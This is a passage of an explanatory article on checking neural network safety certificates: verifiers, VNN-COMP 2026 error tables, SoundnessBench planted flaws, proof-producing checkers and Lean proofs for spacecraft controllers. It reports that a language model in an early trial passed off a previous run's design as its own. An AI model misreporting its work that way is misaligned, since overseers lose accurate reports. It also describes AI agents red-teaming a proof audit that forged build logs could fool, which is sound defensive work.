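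An UNSAT verdict normally comes with nothing that a reader could check so easily. Yang and colleagues get theirs from a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles linear inequalities together with variables that must be 0 or 1. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input $a$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four inequalities describe its output $z$ exactly:

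$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge a,\quad z\le a-l(1-\delta),\quad z\le u\,\delta,\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $z=a$, and setting $\delta=0$ forces $z=0$. With $n$ such units there are up to $2^n$ combinations of switch settings. The solver must rule out all of them, though it can usually discard many at a time. It also tolerates small violations of its inequalities, so in practice it reports that no counterexample exists only when the certificate satisfies its conditions by a small margin.

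A certificate can be useless even when the UNSAT verdict is correct. If $V$ is positive everywhere, the claimed safe set is empty and both conditions hold trivially. Yang and colleagues saw this happen in practice when retraining a network on its counterexamples, which tends to shrink the safe set and in some cases eliminated it. A reader should therefore ask how large the verified set is. It is also worth checking that no step leads from the safe set to a state outside the box, since the verifier never examined what happens there.

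The dynamics also need checking. Yang and colleagues' method requires $f$ and $\pi$ to be piecewise linear, so when a robot's equations of motion are not, they substitute a network trained to approximate them. The verifier's result applies to that network, and they leave the size of its approximation error for later work.

The paper's test problems are available as a benchmark, Cersyve-9, which has nine common control tasks whose states have two to six coordinates. Each task comes with two networks, one from initial training and one after further training on counterexamples. Each file contains the controller, dynamics and constraints, so an outsider can run a verifier on it without rebuilding anything. A rerun wouldn't reveal wrong dynamics in the file, but a reader can check for them by feeding in a few states and comparing the outputs with values calculated from the paper's equations.

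### Bounds and splitting

Many verifiers avoid the search over switches by calculating limits on what a network can output. Consider a network with two ReLU units that both receive the number $x$, and whose output is the first unit minus the second:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The output is zero for every $x$. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output stays above −0.6 when $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units range from 0 to 1, so the lowest difference the method can't exclude is $0-1=-1$. This bound is too low to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$.

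We now split the inputs at 0.5. Both units range from 0 to 0.5 in the lower half and from 0.5 to 1 in the upper half, so the difference between them is at least −0.5 in each. The two halves cover every input, so the output is always above −0.6.

With $n$ equal pieces, the bound is $-1/n$. Proving that the output is above −0.01 therefore takes 101 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that the output is at least 0, even though this is true. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Cutting each of six coordinates into 101 pieces gives about a trillion boxes, so verifiers split only where they need to.

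Linear bound propagation needs fewer pieces because it carries formulas in $x$ through the network instead of plain numbers. Between 0 and 1 each unit equals $x$, so the difference is $x-x=0$ and no split is necessary. When $x$ runs from −1 to 1, the ReLU bends at zero, so the method has to enclose each unit between straight lines. The line $(x+1)/2$ lies above it, and any line $kx$ with $k$ between 0 and 1 lies below it. The difference is therefore at least $kx-(x+1)/2$. This lower bound can fall to −1 with $k=0$ or $k=1$, but it is −0.5 everywhere with $k=\tfrac12$. Verifiers therefore search for good slopes as well as good places to split. In this example, splitting at zero makes the lines exact and gives the true difference of 0.

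A control barrier function needs more than this, because its safety inequality contains the gradient of the network. Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bounds to gradients. A gradient is a product of terms from successive layers, so they need to bound products of quantities known only to lie in a range. For instance, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $ab$ is at least $a+b-1$, which is linear. They enclose the robot's equations similarly, using a straight-line approximation plus a proven limit on its error. The verifier then divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. In each region it tries to prove that the condition holds, then that it fails, and if it can do neither, it splits the region by cutting its longest edge.

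A faster verifier can cut the time for a rerun from half an hour to seconds. Vertovec and colleagues certified six networks completely on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. They ran the same networks through dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic that earlier work had used. dReal took 635 s for a network that their method certified in 1.7 s, and 1,820 s for one that their method certified in 5.8 s. It ran out of time on two others, and they give no dReal result for the last two.

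Network size alone doesn't predict how much computation verification takes. One network with two hidden layers of 64 units needed 1,432 regions, while another of the same shape, for a different system, needed about three million and took 36 minutes. Most of the splitting happens where the certificate's value or the margin in its safety inequality is close to zero. The exact stopping-distance function for the wall robot would be hard to verify this way, because on the boundary of its safe set full braking satisfies the inequality with no margin. Any looseness in the bounds would leave those regions undecided, however small they became.

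The networks in this comparison use smooth activation functions, so Vertovec and colleagues didn't compare their method with verifiers built for ReLU networks. Every network in their results was also valid, so there is little evidence of how quickly the method would detect an invalid one. Yang and colleagues report verified certificates for all nine of their tasks, but they also found that checking a fairly small network could take more than two hours for a system with four state coordinates, far fewer than the dozens a humanoid robot has.

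### A competition between verifiers

The verifiers are complicated programs, and since 2020 their developers have compared them in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Seven tools completed the 2025 edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Thirteen completed the 2026 edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main part of the 2026 contest, the regular track, had 3,373 queries, including some on aircraft collision warnings, image recognition and safety certificates from cersyve.

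The contest also helps outside readers by using one file format for every network, ONNX, and another for every property, VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so developers wrote their own programs to read it, and one verifier could accept a file that another rejected. The 2026 contest introduced a version with a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

The organisers ran all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost, with settings the developers supplied. They published the result files, the scoring scripts and the testing platform, which anyone can install on their own server. This openness matters because several of the competition report's authors belong to teams that entered tools. Outsiders still face some obstacles, because PyRAT, one of the leading tools, is closed source with a free licence for academics, and several others need commercial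 software such as MATLAB or the optimiser Gurobi for at least some tasks.

For cersyve, the contest used 12 networks and allowed about 18 minutes in total. Three tools solved every query, finding six valid certificates and six invalid ones, as one would expect if each task's first network fails and its retrained one passes. Other tools did much worse on the valid certificates. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, found all six violations but proved none of the valid ones. A reader whose rerun returns "unknown" should therefore try a stronger tool.

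### What the penalties catch

A correct answer earned 10 points, an unknown result earned none and an incorrect answer lost 150. A developer who was unsure of an answer would therefore gain on average from submitting it only if it had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. This deterrent was weakened by a rule that counted a negative total on a benchmark as zero in the final ranking, so once a tool's total was negative, further errors on that benchmark did not lower its ranking.

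The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation must provide a counterexample. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the violation is real, every tool that answered UNSAT is wrong. This rule is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check, but it leaves a false UNSAT verdict undetected unless a competitor finds the violation.

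*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which cross-checks missed an unsound verifier. No participant could find a violation for any query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. One verifier, Marabou, returned UNSAT on every query, meaning that no violation existed. The cross-checks had no known violation that could contradict these results. Marabou later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

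Ladner and colleagues list the errors the organisers caught on the regular track in 2026. The middle column also includes cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no usable counterexample.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Queries solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
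| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Five other tools had no recorded errors: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v.

Agate's count is high, but its developer traces many of the errors to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The detailed scores support this. On cersyve, Agate had six penalties, and the best tools found six violations. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, both numbers were 17. Agate apparently found these violations but wrote out the counterexamples incorrectly. The competition's count combines such errors with false UNSAT verdicts, which are far more dangerous for someone relying on a certificate because they would certify an unsafe robot as safe.

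A low error count can also mislead, because the competition can credit a tool with a proof it hasn't made. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If it finds no violation in the range it has seen, it may answer UNSAT. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since a violation could lie between the samples. SobolBox still received credit for 204 UNSAT answers, with only two errors against it. On one benchmark of image-generating networks, it earned credit for nine such answers, while no other tool earned credit for more than eight. Both of its errors were also on that benchmark, and they wiped out its score there.

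### When two opposite answers both counted as correct

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a verifier and a reference program can get slightly different outputs from the same network. Earlier editions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, but this meant that a true property could have an accepted counterexample. Suppose a network computes $1.00001-x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays positive. The property is true because the smallest output is 0.00001. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, one tool could prove the property while another submits $x=1.00005$, where the output is −0.00004, and has it accepted as a counterexample.

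Both answers counted as correct because they applied to different sets of allowed inputs. The tolerance had enlarged one of the sets, and the property is false on that larger set.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must obey the stated limits exactly. The organisers then run it through a fixed version of the standard ONNX software on the type of machine the tool's developers chose. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any UNSAT answer. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the organisers now label the case separately, but they still penalise neither the tool that submitted the counterexample nor any tool that answered UNSAT.

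Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Their reference program also rounds, while many verifiers reason as if arithmetic were exact, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the software version. Rounding inside the verifier matters too. PyRAT's developers say it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors but make no such claim for graphics cards. A reader can reduce these worries by asking for a margin, for example a proof that $y_2$ stays below −0.001 whenever $y_1\le 0$. A margin in the network's output also gives some protection against rounding on the robot's own computer.

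### Tests with answers known in advance

Comparing a verifier with other verifiers can't expose an error that none of them can find. A better test is to run the verifier on a network with a flaw the tester already knows about. Zhou and colleagues built *SoundnessBench* on this idea.

Zhou and colleagues use test networks that sort inputs into two classes. The property to be verified is that the class stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given starting point. They choose a point near a corner of that region and train the network to misclassify it. The point must also be hard to find, because most verifiers begin with a quick attack, a search that follows the network's gradient towards a violation. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns SAT without running its proof machinery.

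These two aims conflict, and Zhou and colleagues needed two tricks to reconcile them. First, the training pushes the wrong class ahead of the right one by only a tiny margin, because a larger margin would guide attacks to the planted point. Second, the network trains against attacks from the latest 300 rounds, not just the current one. Without the earlier attacks, defending against a new attack undid the defence against old ones, and no planted point stayed hidden. After training, the researchers attacked each network with far more effort than a verifier normally spends and dropped every planted point they found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They added 260 ordinary queries with no planted flaw, so that developers can't pass with a verifier that never answers UNSAT.

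The planted flaws exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. A window three numbers wide produces two averages from a row of six numbers if it moves three places at a time, but four if it moves one place at a time. The software calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when the window moved by a different distance, the bounds were for a different network, and the software gave no warning. On one affected network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two splitting modes, each "proved" all nine properties that Zhou and colleagues knew to be false.

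The fault lay in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, so confirming one tool's result with the other would not have provided independent evidence. A second verifier is much more useful if it shares no code with the first, and readers can find this out only if the developers disclose what their tools are built on. The library's developers used the test cases to help fix the bug. Marabou's errors occurred on vision transformers and on one network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect the link to Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

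Passing this benchmark is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs of adjustable size into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tried them on four networks. One bug shrank the input region and the calculated bounds towards the starting point, by 26% to 50% depending on the network and tool, before the verifier gave any false proof. Another made the verifier drop some of the pieces it had split off, and it had to drop 38% to 45% of them in each round. Shrinking the region by 5% already excludes the planted points, which lie at least 98% of the way to the edge, but the networks are probably so hard to verify that a slightly faulty verifier still runs out of time before it reaches the wrong answer. On an easier network, where the verifier finishes, the same fault might produce a false proof.

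Other benchmarks use problems whose correct answers are known mathematically. The SAT ReLU benchmark, part of VNN-COMP, converts logical formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable into networks. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ can represent the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With inputs of 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Fractional inputs would break this encoding, since setting every variable to 0.5 makes every three-part clause look true. The network therefore has a second output that rejects any input other than 0 or 1. Half of the hundred formulas are satisfiable, so the benchmark can expose wrong answers of either kind.

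Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. A tool that returns opposite verdicts on the original and the rewritten version must be wrong about one of them. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs queries whose answers follow from analysis, and reports an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerance in popular verifiers. Queries that provably have no counterexample can expose false alarms, which the planted flaws in *SoundnessBench* can't. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also uses known answers, but tests verifiers on programs. Its 912 pieces of C code range from single activation functions to whole networks, and the right verdict for each was established by construction, exhaustive testing or similar means.

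VNN-COMP 2026 included SAT ReLU and a set of *SoundnessBench* queries, but its scoring rules still relied on disagreements between tools. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using the known answers as the ground truth. A tool with no recorded errors in 2026 may therefore have given false proofs on these benchmarks, if no other tool found the violation. An outsider with the known answers could settle this by comparing them with the published result files.

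### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, took second place in 2026. They had Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and they describe it as "vibe-coded". The code is public. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which teams of specialists have developed over years. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 queries, including all 12 from cersyve, with no recorded errors.

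Open source code lets an outsider try the verifier on new problems and search it for shortcuts, such as instructions that apply only to a particular benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code. When a program is written by hand, a reader can at least assume that somebody once thought about each line and could explain why a bound is correct. That may not be true of Vibecheck, and an explanation from the AI model that wrote it would not be independent. Published theory is of limited help because Vibecheck combines known techniques with a splitting method that its developers call "maybe new", and the references they give for the tool are a blog post and the code itself.

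But the average-pooling bug is a reason not to overstate the difference. The faulty library was public, and experts maintained it and built leading verifiers on it. A test with a known answer exposed the bug, and access to the code then helped people locate and repair it. For any verifier of this size, passing tests with known answers is better evidence of soundness than the possibility that someone has read the source.

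By that standard, Vibecheck's record is good but incomplete. The organisers checked the counterexamples behind its 1,161 SAT answers, so trust in those answers hardly depends on who or what wrote the program. Its 1,947 UNSAT answers are less well supported. No competitor refuted any of them, but that is reassuring mainly for queries that other strong tools also tried to falsify. Many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so any developer could have tuned a tool to them, and an AI agent can edit and test repeatedly much faster than a person can. Nothing in the competition results suggests that Vibecheck is overfitted, but new queries with secret answers would be a fairer test.

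Vibecheck could serve as a second check on a certificate that α,β-CROWN has already approved. It is unclear how independent that check would be, because an AI model trained on public code may repeat that code's assumptions, even if the two programs share no files. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs of their UNSAT verdicts, which a much smaller program could then check.

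## Proofs that a small separate program can recheck

If a verifier outputs a proof with its UNSAT verdict, the reader can ignore the verifier and run only a small checker that tests the proof. Programmers separated proving from checking in this way long before anyone verified neural networks.

### Answers that come with a witness

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes certifying algorithms, which produce a witness along with every output. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but a larger number might too. The equation 6 = 18 − 12 is a witness that rules this out, because any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, 6, and so cannot be larger than 6.

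A wrong answer has no such witness. If a bug made the program return 3, the program would have to write 3 as a multiple of 12 plus a multiple of 18, which is impossible because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The checker therefore works for any program that computes greatest common divisors, however complicated or faulty.

Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, describe how the software library LEDA adopted witnesses. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and an early LEDA program tested whether a given graph has a layout on paper in which no lines cross. It wrongly rejected some graphs. Around 1995 the developers rewrote the library so that its algorithms produced witnesses. The new program returns a layout without crossings when it answers yes, and a part of the graph that has no such layout when it answers no.

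In 1997 George Necula proposed a similar arrangement for software from untrusted sources, called proof-carrying code. The producer supplies a program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the user checks the proof before accepting the program. SAT solvers, which decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, also log proofs. Each step in a log derives a new statement from earlier ones. For example, "a or b" and "not a, or b" together imply "b". If the formula also contains "not b", the log ends in a contradiction, and the formula has no solution. A log may have millions of steps, but each one is easy to check.

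### Why "no violation exists" is harder to prove

Running the network once on a counterexample confirms the violation. To reach an UNSAT verdict, however, the verifier must rule out every combination of ReLU settings. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, with no guarantee that the verifier can discard many at a time.

Some proofs probably have to be very long, so even a simple checker may have a lot to read. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. If every UNSAT query had a short, easily checked proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

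In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, the verifier that wrongly passed a whole benchmark of vision transformers a year later. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. Each proof is structured as a tree.

### A proof tree, step by step

Suppose a small network has two inputs, $r$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between 0.5 and 1. Two ReLU units each receive $r$, and their outputs are $s$ and $t$. The network then computes $x = 1+s-t$ and outputs $x+y$. The claim is that the output is always above 1. This is true because $s$ and $t$ are always equal, so $x$ is always 1. To prove it, the verifier must show that $x+y\le 1$ is impossible.

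The verifier first tries the linear constraints alone. These allow $s=0$, $t=1$ and $y=0.5$, which give $x+y=0.5$ and look like a violation. No real input produces these values, so the verifier has neither a counterexample nor a proof.

It therefore splits the problem at the first ReLU unit into two branches that together cover every input. The unit is inactive in one branch, with $r\le 0$ and $s=0$, and active in the other, with $r\ge 0$ and $s=r$.

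The verifier can now work out what the second unit does. If $r\le 0$, then $t=0$, and if $r\ge 0$, then $t=r$. The proof records such deductions as lemmas, each with its own justification. In both branches $x=1$, so $x\ge 1$ holds at both leaves of the tree. Each leaf therefore contains these three constraints, written so that they all point the same way:

$$x+y\le 1,\qquad -x\le -1,\qquad -y\le -0.5.$$

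Adding them cancels both variables and leaves $0\le -0.5$, which is false. No input in either branch can violate the claim, and the two branches together cover every input.

At each leaf, the witness is a list of multipliers that make the variables cancel. Here they are 1, 1 and 1. If the first constraint were $2x+y\le 2$, they would be 1, 2 and 1. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another. Marabou's proofs list multipliers only for the network's equations. The checker combines the equations, substitutes the upper or lower limit of each remaining variable, and tests whether the result is negative.

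The checker also has to confirm each lemma and check that every split has both its branches. It doesn't have to choose splits or find multipliers, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. One of the bugs that Zhou and colleagues planted in verifiers made them drop branches. A checker would reject the resulting proof because the tree would be incomplete.

### Coverage, size and checking time

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proofs on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original query.

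However, the proofs used a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the same method was run with 16 GB of memory, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out. Lemmas that the final contradictions never used took up much of the space. The paper's program works backwards from each leaf and deletes these lemmas. With this step alone, no query ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT verdicts rose from 82 to 107.

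A second step uses the slack in each contradiction. In the example above, the sum is −0.5, so the constraint $x\ge 1$ is stronger than necessary. If the verifier already had $x\ge 0.7$ without any lemma, the sum would be −0.2 and the proof would still work. The program can then delete the lemma that raised 0.7 to 1. The published pseudocode also deletes a lemma when doing so uses up exactly all the slack, which would leave $0\le 0$ at a leaf instead of a contradiction. The software may handle this case correctly, but if it doesn't, a checker will reject the proof.

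The table gives averages before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 s → 3 s | 87 s → 93 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | 0.55 s → 0.58 s |
| CORA (image recognition) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |

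A few extra seconds of verification cut the time to check the safety certificates by more than ten seconds. Every later reader who checks the proof saves that time too.

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system in which a programmer can both run a program and prove theorems about it. They proved the checker's central mathematical result, that valid multipliers at a leaf rule out a solution. They also proved several facts about how the code handles splits and lemmas, but not yet that the whole program is correct. The extra reliability makes the checker slower.

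Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that this checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. Their tool, PICID, combines Marabou with a SAT solver that logs its proofs. It writes the combined proof in Alethe, a standard format that other teams' software can read. An independent program, Carcara, then checks the proof using exact arithmetic. Carcara is much smaller than PICID, although nobody has formally verified it.

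The next table covers PICID's UNSAT verdicts when it ran without parallel workers. A hole is a step that PICID could not justify and marked as unproved.

| Benchmark | UNSAT verdicts | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Rejected proofs | No proof | Average verification | Average check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 631 s | 503 s |
| cersyve | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 128 s | 45 s |
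| SafeNLP (text) | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 165 s | 67 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 367 s | 18 s |

Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases, which is correct for the 504 proofs that PICID generated, 500 of which were valid. But PICID also settled 54 queries while simplifying them, before it started recording a proof. Including these queries, a reader would get a checkable proof for about 90% of UNSAT verdicts.

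The results for safety certificates are the most useful for robotics, but also the weakest. Only five of the eight UNSAT verdicts on cersyve had a complete, valid proof. Isac and colleagues also found one query on this benchmark for which PICID returned UNSAT even though Marabou had found a violation. The proof had a gap, which showed where in the search the error could be. Someone who saw only the verdict would have accepted a false certificate. A missing or rejected proof leaves the certificate unresolved.

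NeuralSAT, another verifier, produces shorter proofs that leave more work to the checker (Duong and Nguyen, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, 2025). According to Isac and colleagues, the checker has to repeatedly call an optimisation solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT gave 135 UNSAT verdicts, 40 more than PICID, but only 58 of them had proofs that were successfully checked. On the queries that every tool solved, NeuralSAT averaged 49 s to verify and 731 s to check, while PICID averaged 226 s and 114 s. Isac and colleagues built one of the two tools and managed to generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one benchmark, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

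Smaller proofs may also come from smaller networks. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose merging units that behave alike and replacing them with a range of values. If two units each output between 0.9 and 1 and the next layer adds them, the range 1.8 to 2 can replace both. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the simplified network is safe and the other showing that its range of outputs always includes the original network's output. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much it saves.

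### Spacecraft controllers with Lean proofs

Many controllers are simple enough that a proof can cover the controller and its certificate without a neural network verifier. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) takes its name and idea from Necula's proof-carrying code. Language models and classical search methods proposed spacecraft controllers, each paired with a certificate, and a search could return only a design that passed a certificate check. For the best designs, a program also wrote a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

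In the docking problem, the state $z$ consists of the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to its target, and the model moves in steps of one second. The certificate is a function $V$ that satisfies

$$\alpha\|z\|^2\le V(z),\qquad V(z^+)\le \rho\,V(z),$$

where $z^+$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is positive and $\rho$ is less than 1. Because $V$ never rises, the set of states with $V\le c$ is forward invariant. The Lean file proves that every state in this set obeys a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus 0.5 m/s for each metre of distance from the target. A spacecraft that starts in the set therefore obeys the limit at every later step.

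The same inequalities bound the docking time. After $n$ steps, $\alpha\|z_n\|^2$ is at most $\rho^n V(z_0)$. For one typical design, $\rho=0.772$, so after 38 steps $V$ is at most about 0.005% of its starting value. This is small enough to guarantee that the spacecraft is within 2 cm of the target and moving no faster than 2 cm/s.

Jain and colleagues prove such inequalities by writing one side minus the other as a sum of squares. For instance, $2a^2-2ab+b^2$ is never negative because it equals $a^2+(a-b)^2$. Finding the squares may take some work, but a checker only has to multiply them out. The files contain exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result.

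In the pursuit problem, the spacecraft chases a target that can accelerate by up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction. The theorem limits how far the target can stay from the spacecraft, whatever strategy the target uses, whereas a simulation can test only some strategies. For attitude control, where the spacecraft must turn to face a given direction, the proofs cover a limited region of starting states. The paper cites 102 Lean files containing 1,535 theorems.

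Lean's acceptance of a file is not enough to establish its theorems, because the file may introduce its own axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds a false axiom can prove anything. Lean also accepts a proof with an unfinished step if its author marks the gap with "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom. Jain and colleagues therefore use a separate program that lists the axioms behind every theorem and rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

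The first version of this audit accepted a "proof" of a false statement. It read the list of axioms from the build log, the text that appears while Lean processes a file. A file can print its own text there, so it can forge the list. Jain and colleagues found the flaw by having AI agents attack their software. The new audit gets the list directly from Lean, and they test it with a file containing a false axiom, which it must reject.

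The Lean proofs cover only some of the paper's claims. Exact arithmetic outside Lean supports others, such as the docking-time bounds of designs that have no Lean file. Ordinary statistics support the comparisons between language models and classical methods. The plotted flight paths, the simulated attacks and some of the scores that guided the searches come from unverified simulations. In one simulated attack on a pursuit design, the target achieved less than half the separation that the theorem allows, but this does not rule out a cleverer target doing better.

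In an early trial run, a language model with access to the project's files found a good docking design from a previous run and submitted it as its own. The design still passed the certificate check, so the guarantee for the spacecraft was unaffected, but any claim about the model's skill as a designer would have been false. Jain and colleagues excluded the run and hid old results from the model in later runs.

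### What a reader still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a successful check to establish the guarantee. Proofs remove the verifier from this base, but several other things remain in it.

The formal statement is one of them, because a checker can't verify whether a theorem matches what its author meant. The theorem may, for example, be about an empty safe set. Jain and colleagues guard against this in their attitude proofs by also proving that the region contains at least one state. Their speed-limit theorem covers only the instants when the controller acts, so it does not rule out a higher speed between steps.

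A reader must also trust the translation from the network or controller into the formal statement. PICID's proofs start from equations that its own software has already simplified, and no proof covers this simplification. If the software translated the network incorrectly, Carcara could accept a valid proof about a different network. Jain and colleagues had a similar problem because their certificate files contain only the combined coefficients of the spacecraft, the time step and the controller. For each design, they therefore added a second Lean file that states these parts separately and proves that together they give the certified equations. Even a correct translation doesn't show that the formal model matches the physical machine.

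Even a short checker can be wrong. LEDA includes a program for finding the largest possible number of separate pairs in a graph. Its checker fits on one page, and Mehlhorn used to argue that such programs were simple enough to assume correct. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove this one correct, they found that it never tested whether the pairs belonged to the graph. Suppose Ann can work with Bob, and Bob with Cem, but Ann and Cem cannot work together. At most one pair is possible. The checker would have accepted Ann and Cem as that pair, because the number of pairs was right. Abdulaziz and colleagues point out that the proof of the corrected checker covers a hand-made translation into C, not LEDA's original C++ program.

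The checker's arithmetic is also part of the trusted base. Suppose a leaf contains the constraints $a\ge 0.1$, $b\ge 0.2$ and $a+b\le 0.3$. The values $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ satisfy all three, so there is no contradiction. But standard floating-point software cannot store these decimals exactly, and it calculates $0.3-0.1-0.2$ as about $-3\times 10^{-17}$. A checker that relies on this negative result would accept a false proof, while one that treats the decimals as exact fractions gets zero and rejects it.

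The trusted base also includes the computer, the compiler and the rules of logic, but thousands of other people rely on these and would probably notice a serious fault. Far fewer people read the formal statement and the translation for a particular robot, so an auditor should spend most of their time on those two.

### Whether a proof is worth its cost

Extra running time is the least serious drawback of producing checkable proofs, since ten more minutes of computing is little for a certificate that a robot will depend on for years. A more serious drawback is that developers can use fewer kinds of network and fewer verification methods. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and the largest in its tests had about a thousand units. The fastest verifiers get much of their speed from approximate bounds that PICID leaves out because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs. Proving the verifier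 itself correct is even more restrictive for now. Isac and colleagues mention one verifier proved correct this way, Rocq-NN-Roll, which can handle networks of only a few units.

In return, the reader no longer needs to know who wrote the verifier or how. A proof is just as good if the verifier is closed source or was written by an AI model, as Vibecheck was. The reader also doesn't need the verifier itself, its licence or its exact settings. A company may even be able to keep the network secret, because researchers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs that can convince an outsider that a network passed verification without revealing its weights.

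Developers can avoid most of the extra computing time by generating proofs only for their final design. Elboher and colleagues propose running a fast verifier first and starting the slower, proof-producing one only after an UNSAT verdict. Jain and colleagues likewise generated Lean proofs only for selected designs. Checking a docking certificate in exact arithmetic took milliseconds, so they could run that check on every candidate.

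Leaving certificates until the end is much riskier, as another of their docking experiments shows. They ran the same search with and without a rule that reserved half the places in each round for designs with valid certificates. Both runs ranked designs by simulated performance and produced 10,120 new ones. With the rule, 515 of the new designs had a valid certificate, and without it none did. Jain and colleagues then looked for fresh certificates for the 9,399 designs from the run without the rule that passed a basic stability test, and found two. The rest may be safe, and a different kind of certificate might prove it, but an outside reader would have only the simulations to go on.

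## From the verified model to the robot that runs

A proof can pass every check and still not describe the robot accurately. Proofs usually assume exact numbers, continuous time and perfect sensors, but a robot's processor rounds numbers, its controller runs at intervals, and its brakes wear. An outside reader can notice these differences only if the developers publish evidence about the robot as well as the proof.

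### The same sum in a different order

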